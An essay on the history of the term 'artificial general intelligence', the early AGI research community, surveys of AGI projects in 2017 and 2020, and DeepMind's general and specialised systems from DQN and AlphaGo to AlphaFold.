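Peter Voss, an electronics engineer who had built a software company up to 400 employees, credits Deep Blue's victory to its engineers' ingenuity, not to any intelligence in the machine. After leaving his company, he was bothered that software had no common sense and couldn't learn, and he spent five years studying what intelligence is. Around 2000 he began looking for other people who wanted to build thinking machines and found about a dozen, according to *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a blog post that relays his account.

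Ben Goertzel was one of these researchers. As a student in the 1980s, he chose a doctorate in mathematics because the specialised programs then popular in computer science departments had little to do with what he privately called "real AI". In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, interviewed him for *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. MIRI hoped to found a research field of its own and wanted to know how he had done it. Goertzel said that until about 2002 he hadn't tried to win others over to real AI, because it seemed hopeless.

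### A title for a book

In 2001 Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin began collecting chapters for a book by researchers working toward general AI. Contributors took some effort to find, because they had to be doing such work and be willing to appear in a book about it. Goertzel's working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, since specialised AI is real too. He was doing some specialised work himself, for instance on genetic data.

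Goertzel asked friends for a better term. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Goertzel gives two reasons for rejecting it. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built systems like Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines really have minds. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind in the late 1990s and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The phrase kept the familiar "AI" and recalled the general intelligence, or g, that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but took it because nobody offered anything better.

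Voss remembers it differently. He told InTechnology, an Intel podcast, that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together in 2002. Goertzel's story has also changed. In AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he says that either Legg or Voss proposed the phrase in an email discussion, and that both may think they invented it. Pei Wang, another former Webmind employee, wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the others worried about how "GAI" would sound to Americans. The accounts are consistent if one man proposed the phrase and the rest agreed to it, and Legg is the likelier one, since Goertzel named him alone in both of his earlier accounts. Their memories aren't very exact in any case, since Goertzel and Voss both date the book to 2005 and Springer published it in 2006.

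Goertzel didn't know that the phrase was already in print. Its earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, warned about AI's role in future wars. Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do essentially any industrial or military job that now needs a human mind. It didn't have to be conscious. He pointed out that people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to war, and that this had limited how fast the superpowers could arm. He argued that machines that replaced people would remove this limit, and that rival states might then race to build weapons until one of them struck first. He wanted arms-control treaties and, eventually, a single international security system. Goertzel heard of the paper only years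 later, and it seems to have had no influence on his circle.

### Bethesda and Memphis

Goertzel told MIRI that a main reason he wanted a community was to make it easier to "attract a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators" for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage work beyond his own approach. People seldom volunteer a motive like that if it isn't true. His statement also comes close to the charge that the label "AGI" serves fundraising. But the money was for research he had started at sixteen, and for years there was very little of it.

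Bruce Klein, his co-organiser, was a futurist whose main aim in life was human immortality. He met Goertzel when he came to film him for a documentary, and Goertzel persuaded him that a good way to approach immortality would be to build AGI systems that could solve the biology of ageing. They began working together in 2005, and Klein tried to find investors for Goertzel's research, with little success. He concluded that raising the profile of AGI in general first would make it easier to raise money for their own version, so they planned a conference.

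They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. Wang puts the attendance at around 40 researchers. Admission was free, to attract the right people, so Klein and Goertzel paid for the workshop from their limited savings, mostly Klein's. Goertzel (2007), writing in a journal of Terasem, a movement that hopes to extend life through technology, called it probably the first large "collision between academic AI guys and radical futurists". The academic and industry researchers included Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, and Sam Adams, who led an IBM project on simulating the mind. The futurists included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for designing AI to be friendly to humans, and Hugo de Garis, who wanted to build artificial brains by evolving neural circuits. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two groups was. The workshop ended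 with panel discussions on how to develop AGI responsibly and how soon it would arrive.

Goertzel came away convinced that many AI researchers had general ambitions, and in some cases projects, that they hid to protect their reputations. In 2013 he said they had been "ashamed to admit it to their peers". He had written much the same within a year of the workshop, remarking that the academics there were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work, which makes it less likely that the later account is a founder's legend. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2006 book, complained that people treated the subject like the search for a perpetual-motion machine. Andrew Ng, a leading mainstream machine learning researcher, gives some support to this account. He co-organised a workshop on human-level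 AI at the NeurIPS conference in the mid-2000s, and recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?* that the topic was controversial.

It is less clear how much an interest in AGI harmed anyone's career. None of these people names a researcher who lost a job or a grant over it, and Ng's career plainly survived. According to Wang, the subject was becoming less taboo between 2004 and 2007 but was still far from popular. Goertzel estimated that at an AI conference of 2,000 people, at least 50 now wanted to talk about human-level intelligence. The risk of showing an interest was probably greater for people without an established name, and for anyone who didn't want colleagues to see them on a programme with immortalists.

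The University of Memphis, where Franklin taught, hosted the first full conference in 2008, and the community has met every year since. Goertzel treated the conferences as his own project, writing to likely researchers one by one and searching other conferences' websites for names. He invited people who didn't think of themselves as AGI researchers to give the main talks, and he advertised through AAAI, the main American association for AI. Wang looked after the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which the AGI Society has published since 2009. He chose quality over quantity, and the journal stayed small. In 2013 the Science Citation Index didn't yet cover it, and Goertzel observed that many academics earn "university brownie points" only for papers in journals the index covers. Researchers who needed tenure therefore had good reason to publish elsewhere.

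Mainstream AI researchers became a little more open to AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011), a group that included researchers from IBM, several universities and Goertzel's company Novamente, set out a practical goal for measuring progress towards AGI. Their paper appeared in AAAI's *AI Magazine*, and Goertzel counts this as a sign of the growing legitimacy that the conferences had brought.

### Designs for a whole mind

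The group agreed on very little about method, and Goertzel wanted it that way. He thought earlier writers on human-level AI, such as Nilsson and McCarthy, had tended to tie the goal to one approach, so he deliberately didn't build on their discussions. He kept the conferences open to any approach aimed at advanced AGI.

Many participants worked on cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for a whole mind, with parts for functions such as perception, memory and choosing actions. A programmer or the program itself then adds knowledge about particular tasks. Examples include Newell's Soar and Franklin's LIDA, which tried to put many psychological theories into one program. Goertzel's own system, also called Novamente, combined probabilistic logic with evolutionary methods, in which a computer varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. He and his colleagues had to more or less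 reinvent most of what they borrowed before the ideas would work together. In one experiment they used repeated partial rewards to teach the system to play fetch in a simulated world, leaving out most of the system's other parts to study the logic on its own.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives a program ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer counts only about a thousandth as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. Hutter argued that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. AIXI is uncomputable because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. Hutter also defined a reduced version that considers only programs up to a fixed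 length and running time, but a limit of 100 bits would still leave about 10³⁰ programs to consider.

Because Wang's NARS has to reason with insufficient knowledge, it treats no belief about the world as final, and attaches two numbers to each one. If w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ the part of it that is favourable, then

frequency = w⁺ / w, confidence = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. If NARS has met four ravens and three were black, the belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After a hundred ravens, 75 of them black, the frequency is the same and the confidence is 0.99. The program can act on a shaky belief now and revise it later.

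Most machine learning still followed the pattern of DARPA's speech contests, with one task and one score. An AGI project, as Wang describes it, starts from a theory of intelligence, turns the theory into a formal model and then writes a program that follows the model. That leaves no obvious test to run along the way. After the Bethesda workshop, Goertzel, Franklin, Wang and Alexei Samsonovich compared their four designs by each answering a list of questions that Goertzel had written. The answers appear unedited in Goertzel and Wang (2007), in the workshop's proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel (2014) still considered ways of measuring partial progress controversial, though he thought a finished human-level AGI, such as a robot that could graduate from university, would be relatively easy to recognise.

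I suspect that this hurt them more than any prejudice, because nobody could say how good a design was until somebody finished it.

### Two objections

Wang and Goertzel opened the proceedings by answering eight common doubts about their research, including that AGI is impossible, that it is too early to work on it and that it is dangerous. Two of the doubts concerned whether their work was separate from AI research.

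Some critics said that current AI already included AGI. They argued that people working separately on vision, language and planning were already building the parts of a general system, so a new name added nothing. Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter contains the group's main reply. They granted that solving narrow problems helps to some extent, but held that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. Most researchers had concluded from the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project that integrated general systems were a bad idea, but Pennachin and Goertzel blamed the project's lack of any underlying theory of mind.

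The argument is reasonable, but the main practical evidence Pennachin and Goertzel offered was their own experience with Novamente, which was unfinished. Later developments partly support each side. As Pennachin and Goertzel would have expected, nobody made language models general by joining separately built modules for vision, planning and reasoning. But the models came out of mainstream machine learning. Engineers trained them on a single task with a clear score, predicting the next word, and through that training the models developed a broad range of abilities.

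The other objection was that AGI is nothing but hype. The group was unusually candid about its results. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that none of the approaches in their book had been terribly successful as AGI, and that the approaches contradicted one another, so many of the contributors had to be badly wrong. In his preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel called the topic "far from a frivolous one" and defended it by pointing to the detail of the new designs, which now included some experiments as well as theory.

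These researchers were much less careful about timing. In their preface to the first book, Goertzel and Pennachin said that AGI work differed from ordinary AI research because it aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. In the preface to the second, Goertzel was confident that another volume in two or three years would show the field "yet further dramatically advanced". In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel instead wrote that the field's foundations needed to be explored and clarified. That is respectable work after a decade, but it isn't what Goertzel had promised. However, the group attracted hardly any of the money that hype usually brings in.

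### A field, a movement or both

Much about the early AGI community looks like a social movement. Its organisers had a cause, chose a name partly for how people would react to it, and recruited. They moved in transhumanist circles, among people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Goertzel, who knew Voss from those circles, became vice chairman of Humanity+, a transhumanist nonprofit. He disliked the phrase "human-level AI" because he thought it set the goal too low. Klein later did the organising behind Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis fronted. The university is named after the singularity, a predicted moment when self-improving machines transform the world. Critics in the 2020s argued that the whole pursuit of AGI descends from an ideology these circles shared.

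That description doesn't fit everyone who came to the conferences. Hutter was building on Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction from the 1960s, Paul Rosenbloom came from Soar, and Selmer Bringsjord's logical approach goes back to McCarthy. These lines of research predated the AGI label and would very likely have continued without it. A transhumanist network did much of the organising, but a good part of the science came from people with no evident interest in immortality. Goertzel says nobody can assess how much his efforts mattered, because nobody knows how AI would have developed without them.

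AGI research was incomplete as a scientific field. It had a conference, a journal and a society, but Wang concedes that its community has yet to converge on a common objective or technology. He still considers it recognisably different from mainstream AI, and in Fast Company Middle East's *‘Godfather of AI’ says there isn’t a consensus* he describes its members as people who "want to build a thinking machine" rather than tools.

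Even so, some of them built tools for a living. Goertzel ran a bioinformatics company and later worked for a firm that used AI for financial prediction, and Voss's technology handles calls for the retailer 1-800-Flowers. The Bethesda group didn't have the kind of separate funding that the frontier laboratories later had, so specialised AI probably paid for much of its AGI research.

### What the large companies took up

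Technology companies later adopted the name AGI. By 2024, according to Fast Company Middle East, Amazon's head scientist for the Alexa voice assistant had become its head scientist for AGI. Legg, who had done his doctorate under Hutter, also came to work for one of these companies.

They took very little of the technical work. Wang writes that the large companies' "steps towards AGI" either extend deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, or combine existing AI techniques. Pennachin and Goertzel gave neural networks one paragraph in their survey and noted that the approach had produced fewer direct attempts at AGI than symbolic AI had. They allowed that someone might achieve AGI "by methods totally unrelated to those described here". In 2007 Goertzel predicted that research on general intelligence would revive within five to fifteen years, and that a single exciting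 announcement would make the field explode. OpenAI, which had taken almost nothing from his designs, released ChatGPT in November 2022, at the end of that range.

Voss doesn't think language models are the way to build AGI. He told InTechnology that they can't learn from experience as a child does, because their makers train them once and the core of the model is then fixed. He also thinks they form concepts badly. When a program places words according to how they occur in text, he says, "dog" ends up closer to "cat" than to "puppy". Voss sells a rival technology, but his point about learning is serious, and GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory is consistent with it.

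He still sees a use for language models. One of his biggest worries had been how to give a machine common-sense knowledge, because he thought typing it in by hand, as Lenat's staff were doing for Cyc, would take thousands of years of human work. He now expects to extract that knowledge from language models, with his own system checking one model's answers against another's.

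## Two counts of AGI projects and their stated goals, 2017 and 2020

Earlier surveys of AGI research compared the technical designs of selected projects. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum tried to list every active project in the world and record who ran it and what they wanted AGI for. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, and he wanted facts for a debate that had mostly been about hypothetical developers. He found 45 projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72.

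The 2020 count uses data collected mostly between June and September of that year, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it describes AGI work before language models became popular products.

### Finding the projects

Both surveys relied on public information. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the 2017 survey drew on keyword searches, eight years of the AGI community's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, eleven technical surveys and two online lists. The 2020 team also searched Crunchbase, a company database, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey.

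To qualify, a project had to either call itself an AGI project or be trying to build something that people consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to show some activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. The list includes Uber's AI laboratory, although Uber shut it in 2020.

The rule was stricter for groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, which were included only if they said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought there were too many such groups to assess one by one, and that including them all would merely have shown that deep learning was common.

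Projects didn't have to use the term "AGI" to be listed. The team included Blue Brain, at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, and the Human Brain Project, a European consortium led from the same institute, because both simulated brains and the team classed a simulated brain as a kind of AGI. The Human Brain Project's stated purposes were to study disease, understand cognition and reduce experiments on animals.

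### From 45 projects to 72

Nearly all of the increase from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 came from better searching. Using their new methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 26 were found through Crunchbase, GitHub or a reader. Without those sources, the 2020 total would have been 46, one more than the 2017 count.

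The apparent shift toward private corporations needs the same correction. In 2020, 39 projects were at least partly in private corporations and 15 at least partly in academic institutions. Public corporations and nonprofits had six each, governments had three, and seven projects had no institution. Four projects are counted in two categories. On the original 2017 list, academic projects outnumbered those in private corporations by 20 to 11. But among the 70 projects now known to have been active that year, private corporations already led by 32 to 21. The later search used a database of companies, so it mostly added companies.

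A smaller shift still occurred after 2017, with seven more projects in private corporations and six fewer in universities. The team traced the academic decline mainly to project leaders who left. For example, Stuart Shapiro of the State University of New York at Buffalo retired, and SNePS, which had publications going back to 1969, became inactive. If AGI work had been a good route to an academic career, I'd expect younger colleagues to have taken over more of these projects. But many ordinary university projects also end when a professor leaves, so this is only weak evidence that AGI work carried less prestige.

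Each project counts once, whatever its size. Thirty of the 72 had about five full-time people or fewer, and some seem to have been one person's hobby. Only Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI had roughly 50 people or more. Small companies dominate the count, but they would make up a much smaller share if it measured researchers instead.

### Coding the goals

Fitzgerald and colleagues coded a project's goals only from explicit statements by the project or its members, especially its leaders. They ignored the surrounding context and anything a parent organisation said. A project could have several goals, and 19 of the 72 did.

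| Stated goal | Purpose given for building AGI | Projects active in 2017 (70) | Projects active in 2020 (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | To benefit humanity as a whole, for instance by reducing poverty or disease | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual | The achievement itself, or the knowledge AGI could produce | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | To benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI | 3 | 5 |
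| Profit | To make money for the builders | 4 | 3 |
| Ecocentric | To benefit natural ecosystems | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | To benefit nonhuman animals | 3 | 3 |
| Unspecified | No statement clear enough to code | 17 | 18 |

Intellectual goals were slightly more common than humanitarian ones on the original list of 45 projects, 23 to 19. The order reversed mostly because the wider search brought in more companies, so the reversal is not evidence that researchers changed their minds.

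The team could code a project's goal from only a few statements, as it did for DeepMind. It coded DeepMind's goal as humanitarian because DeepMind wrote that it used its technologies "for widespread public benefit and scientific discovery", and that AI would help humanity with its greatest challenges, from climate change to healthcare. The team admitted that the mention of climate change could have been ecocentric, but chose "humanitarian" because DeepMind had presented climate change as a problem for humanity.

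The reference to scientific discovery could also have been coded as "intellectual". GoodAI, a Czech company that wanted to "help humanity and understand the universe", got both codes.

DeepMind counts as a public corporation because Google owned it, but under the rule about parent organisations, Google's stated goals could not affect the goals listed for DeepMind. The rest of the entry is also inferred from public information. DeepMind counts as active on safety because it worked with OpenAI on long-term safety research. Its military connections are "unspecified" because Google had many American defence contracts but none that seemed related to DeepMind.

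Some of the codes for people from the AGI community look odd. The team coded Hutter's AIXI as humanitarian and not as intellectual, based on a passage in his book arguing that human-level AI would have enormous implications for society and is worth pursuing for its benefits. Goertzel led two projects on the list. OpenCog has no specified goal, while SingularityNET, an online market for AI programs, has four: humanitarian, transhumanist, ecocentric and animal welfare. Goertzel presumably didn't want different things from AGI for each project. The codes describe what each project had published, which is useful to know but doesn't establish anyone's motives.

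Fitzgerald and colleagues described their method as interpretive, especially the coding of goals, and invited readers to check the evidence, most of which they printed project by project.

### Companies for humanity, academics for knowledge

In 2017, Baum found a split between academic projects with the stated goal of advancing knowledge and companies with the stated goal of benefiting humanity. The split remained in 2020, when 26 of the 45 projects in private or public corporations had stated humanitarian goals and 12 of the 15 academic projects had stated intellectual ones.

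Projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity were more likely to acknowledge that AGI might be dangerous, or to work on making it safe, than projects whose only stated goal was knowledge. Of the 72 projects, 38 had no identifiable position on safety, and the 2020 survey found many small companies among those 38.

Nine projects had military connections, and eight of those stated intellectual goals. Most were university groups with research grants from American agencies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, among them Soar, Newell's old project, and Franklin's group at Memphis. The ninth, Lenat's Cyc, had received a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the researchers and their institutions had set the goals, with little influence from the armed forces. In their funding, these academics look much like the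 rest of the field, since the same agencies had supported specialised AI for decades.

The split in goals is probably real, but it may partly reflect whom each group was addressing. Professors have to persuade reviewers that their work adds to knowledge, while companies need customers, recruits and public goodwill, and a stated goal of "benefiting humanity" helps with all three.

A bigger problem is that nobody coded the goals of specialised AI projects in the same way, so these figures cannot show how AGI researchers differ from others in AI. A university vision laboratory would probably also cite knowledge as a goal, and a company selling medical software would probably cite helping people. The figures do suggest that AGI projects had no single stated purpose, and that a project's institution was a good predictor of the purpose it gave.

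### Companies that didn't mention profit

Only three of the 45 corporate projects received the profit code, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that this probably understated how many had profit as a goal. Several companies were clearly selling products or services. Graphen advertised products ready for business use, and the Swiss company NNAISENSE invited website visitors to discuss how it could automate their business. Neither received the profit code, because neither said it was building AGI to make money.

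The evidence is weak for two of the three projects coded as having a profit goal. Voss's company, AGi3, said that it aimed to develop and commercialise AGI. But the evidence for the other two, Curious AI in Finland and Xephor Solutions in Austria, consists of promises to customers, such as savings on existing IT systems. These promises don't show a profit goal as the team defines it, which is making money for the builders.

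OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, but by 2020 it had set up a capped-profit company and Microsoft had invested $1 billion. In the 2020 count, the team added "private corporation" to OpenAI's type of institution but kept humanitarianism as its only stated goal. This followed their rule, because OpenAI still described its purpose as an AGI that benefits people. Under that rule, an organisation could start raising money from investors without any change in its recorded goals.

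A company that didn't mention profit wasn't necessarily hiding a motive, either. Some companies may have wanted revenue to pay for research they cared about more. GoodAI denied that it was about making money at all, and Vicarious, a San Francisco company with tens of millions of dollars from investors, had reportedly chosen a legal form that let it put social benefit ahead of profit. Testing such commitments would require seeing what the companies did when the two aims conflicted, which the surveys didn't measure.

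Intelligent Artifacts, an American firm coded as humanitarian, said it wanted to improve business, humanity and the world, and added that "building a true AGI is just plain fun".

### Who was left out

Fitzgerald and colleagues chose which deep-learning groups to count by how the groups described themselves. They left out Google Brain, Google's other large AI group, because they judged that it wasn't focused enough on AGI, though it had worked with DeepMind on AGI research. In 2017 researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in the company had published the transformer, the type of neural network OpenAI used for its GPT models. The list includes Drayker, a Brazilian venture that described itself as a federation and embassy, had one visible member and expected to complete its first main projects between 2027 and 2030.

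The team also examined Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found no AGI project at any of them. Under the same rule, Amazon would now count because it has since appointed a head scientist for AGI, whether or not its researchers' daily work has changed much.

The team set aside another 39 projects that claimed a focus on AGI or something close to it but showed little or no sign of working on it. Most were small companies, though a few were reading lists. The team suggested that some used terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" to attract attention, for instance from search engines. This somewhat supports the view that "AGI" is a marketing label, at least for companies at the edge of the field. But the team couldn't rule out that some of these projects were doing AGI work in private.

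For these reasons, the surveys provide only limited evidence about the research agenda, the most important of the four tests. Two deep-learning groups could do the same work, yet only one might be listed because it had declared a more ambitious aim. The surveys are better evidence of how groups see their own work. In 2020, at least 72 projects in some 37 countries were working on what they or others regarded as AGI, while most AI researchers worked on narrower problems.

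### Since 2020

The 2020 survey seems to be the latest count of its kind, though a less well-known one may exist. A student thesis by Menchaca at the University of Mississippi sorted some American and Chinese projects into types, but took them from existing lists, including the 2017 one. Fitzgerald and colleagues said that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape would look substantially different from the one they had described. A new survey would need different rules for which projects to include, because many more deep-learning companies now call AGI their goal and a rule that once kept the list short would no longer do so.

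Of the four largest projects, the two that simulated brains have ended. The Human Brain Project finished in 2023, when its ten years of European funding ended, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. The other two, OpenAI and DeepMind, have grown much larger. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which had not been on the list.

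## DeepMind, where general and specialised systems were built side by side

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis at University College London, and in November 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. The company set out to build AGI, but its most honoured product only predicts the shapes of proteins. Because the same managers ran both kinds of work, mostly for the same owner, DeepMind is a good case for checking whether general and specialised systems need different research.

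### Three founders and their backers

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before he took a doctorate on memory and imagination. In August 2010 he spoke about building AGI at the Singularity Summit, a gathering of futurists in San Francisco. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article from early 2019, Hassabis argued that one group of researchers had failed by trying to write down all the rules of thought, and that another was wasting its effort copying the brain's wiring. He wanted to borrow the brain's methods, such as the way it appears to learn by replaying experiences during sleep.

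Hassabis's reason was scientific. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, he recalled that he had wanted to know what time and reality are, decided there were too many such questions for one lifetime, and set out to build a tool that would help scientists with all of them. His business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which confused the few British venture capitalists he approached. He says he would have done the work in a university if the company had failed. He was already famous when he said this, but according to Hodson the company's mission statement hadn't changed since 2010.

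Legg cared more about the machine itself. He had written his thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview, while he was helping to build advanced AI, he called it his number one risk for the century. Suleyman was more interested in social problems. He had left Oxford without a degree and helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims. At DeepMind he started the health division, whose program Streams was meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse.

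The first investors were paying for AGI in particular. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million. He had told the previous year's Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI, invested later and ended up with about 1 per cent, according to a comment, apparently his own, in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Elon Musk said afterwards that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than for the return.

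Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million according to Hodson, or about $650 million according to others. The company had cash in hand and a plan to fund its research by making games, so Hassabis didn't have to sell. He wanted Google's money and computing power without losing control. One of Hodson's anonymous sources said the companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. Another said all three founders sat on the board.

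DeepMind's founders kept asking Google for more independence. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a newspaper report that one of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research.

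Google took over DeepMind's health division in 2018, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. Hodson found that it hadn't interfered much with the rest of DeepMind, even though DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. Judged by its funding, DeepMind began as a separate enterprise and became part of a company that paid for every kind of AI. The founders' attempts to write AGI into the terms show that they thought it needed different ownership, which they didn't get.

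### Games, with less and less built in

DeepMind started with Atari video games from the 1970s. The program received only the screen's pixels, about 20,000 by Hassabis's count, and the score. It had no built-in information about where the ball was or what a bat did. For months it lost at Pong without winning a point. Meanwhile, the company was spending its first couple of million, and Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early.

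The method, called DQN, combined a neural network with reinforcement learning. For each screen s and each joystick action a, the network estimated Q(s, a), the total score the program could expect to collect from there. After every move it compared that estimate with a better-informed one,

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the points it had just won, s′ is the next screen, the maximum is the network's estimate for the best action there, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later points count slightly less. If a move wins nothing but leads to a screen worth 10, and γ is 0.99, the target is 9.9. Training then pushed the estimate towards the target. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned in much the same way, except that Samuel chose the features of the board himself. DQN also stored past moments of play and trained on them again in random order, which resembled the replay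 Hassabis had talked about in 2010.

By 2015 a single DeepMind design, with the same settings throughout, had learned 49 Atari games and reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. But each game required training a new network from scratch.

Go was harder, because it has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions and no simple way to tell who is ahead. AlphaGo used one network to suggest plausible moves and another to estimate who would win, so its search could skip nearly all of those positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Over the next three years DeepMind rebuilt the program several times, each time giving it less knowledge of the game to start with.

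| Program | What DeepMind took out | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Nothing yet | Millions of positions from human games, hand-made descriptions of the board, the rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The human games and the hand-made descriptions | The rules, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent if you rotate or reflect it |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The rotation trick and most of the tuning for Go | The rules of whichever game it was learning: Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess) |
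| MuZero (2019) | The rules, as a means of looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, and the score or result |

AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Human examples had apparently been holding the earlier program back. AlphaZero then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program full of human knowledge, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing six.

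MuZero removed something more basic, the need to be given the rules. AlphaZero could look ten moves ahead because it used the rules as an exact simulator to work out the position after any move. A program playing Atari games has no such simulator, and neither does a person crossing a road. MuZero learned its own model of the game, which predicted only what planning requires: the next reward, the likely best move and the eventual result. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

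A team that only wanted a champion Go program could have stopped in 2016, and a company selling chess software would have no reason to care whether the same code could learn shogi. Hassabis explained DeepMind's choice to go further in an interview published by O'Reilly as *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*, saying, "Games are just our training domain." This is good evidence that the aim of building general systems changed the research agenda.

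But only the learning method was general. A copy of MuZero trained on chess couldn't play Go, and the trained programs were as narrow as Deep Blue. Hodson notes that the Breakout program would have failed if someone had moved its paddle up slightly. Games also have a score, which most of life doesn't. Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told him anonymously that they doubted this route would lead to AGI, because the focus on simulated worlds made it hard to deal with the lack of a score outside games.

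### AlphaFold, with everything built in

Hassabis began the protein project as soon as he got back from Seoul, where AlphaGo had played Lee. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read the chain easily, but measuring the shape often took months or years. They had published shapes for about 150,000 of some 200 million known proteins. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, so trying them all was hopeless.

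In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says he looks for problems with an enormous number of possibilities, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Go has all three, and proteins nearly do. He also wants problems whose solutions open up new branches of research.

Every two years the organisers of a contest called CASP give teams the chains of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. It works like DARPA's speech evaluations, with one task, hidden answers and one main score:

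GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018. AlphaFold 2, a new design, had a median score of 92.4 in 2020, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

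Parts of AlphaFold 2 came from general machine learning. Its core was attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, which lets a network learn which parts of its input are relevant to each other. DeepMind also hid parts of the input and trained the network to fill them in, as others did with words in text, and added the network's own most confident predictions to the training data.

The rest was about proteins:

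- The program first searched databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often has to go with a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across species are probably neighbours in the folded shape.
- The network kept a table of every pair of amino acids and updated it in triangles. If A is 6 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart, and the design pushed the network towards estimates that fit together in this way.
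- The last stage treated each amino acid as a small rigid piece to move and rotate in space. It used known bond lengths and angles, and the training penalised shapes that chemistry rules out.

Little of this would help a program to play Go or translate French. During the same years, one group at DeepMind was removing knowledge from its programs while another was adding all it could find. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that they had used every technique they knew because most people thought there was too little data.

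Data probably explains the difference better than the goal does. A Go program can play itself millions of times overnight, so it doesn't need human games. New protein structures can't be measured that easily, so AlphaFold also needed knowledge of chemistry and evolution. AlphaFold 3, which in 2024 extended the predictions to how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, relied less on related proteins and dropped much of the built-in geometry. This brought the specialised system somewhat closer to MuZero's approach, though it still did one job.

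### Two Olympiads

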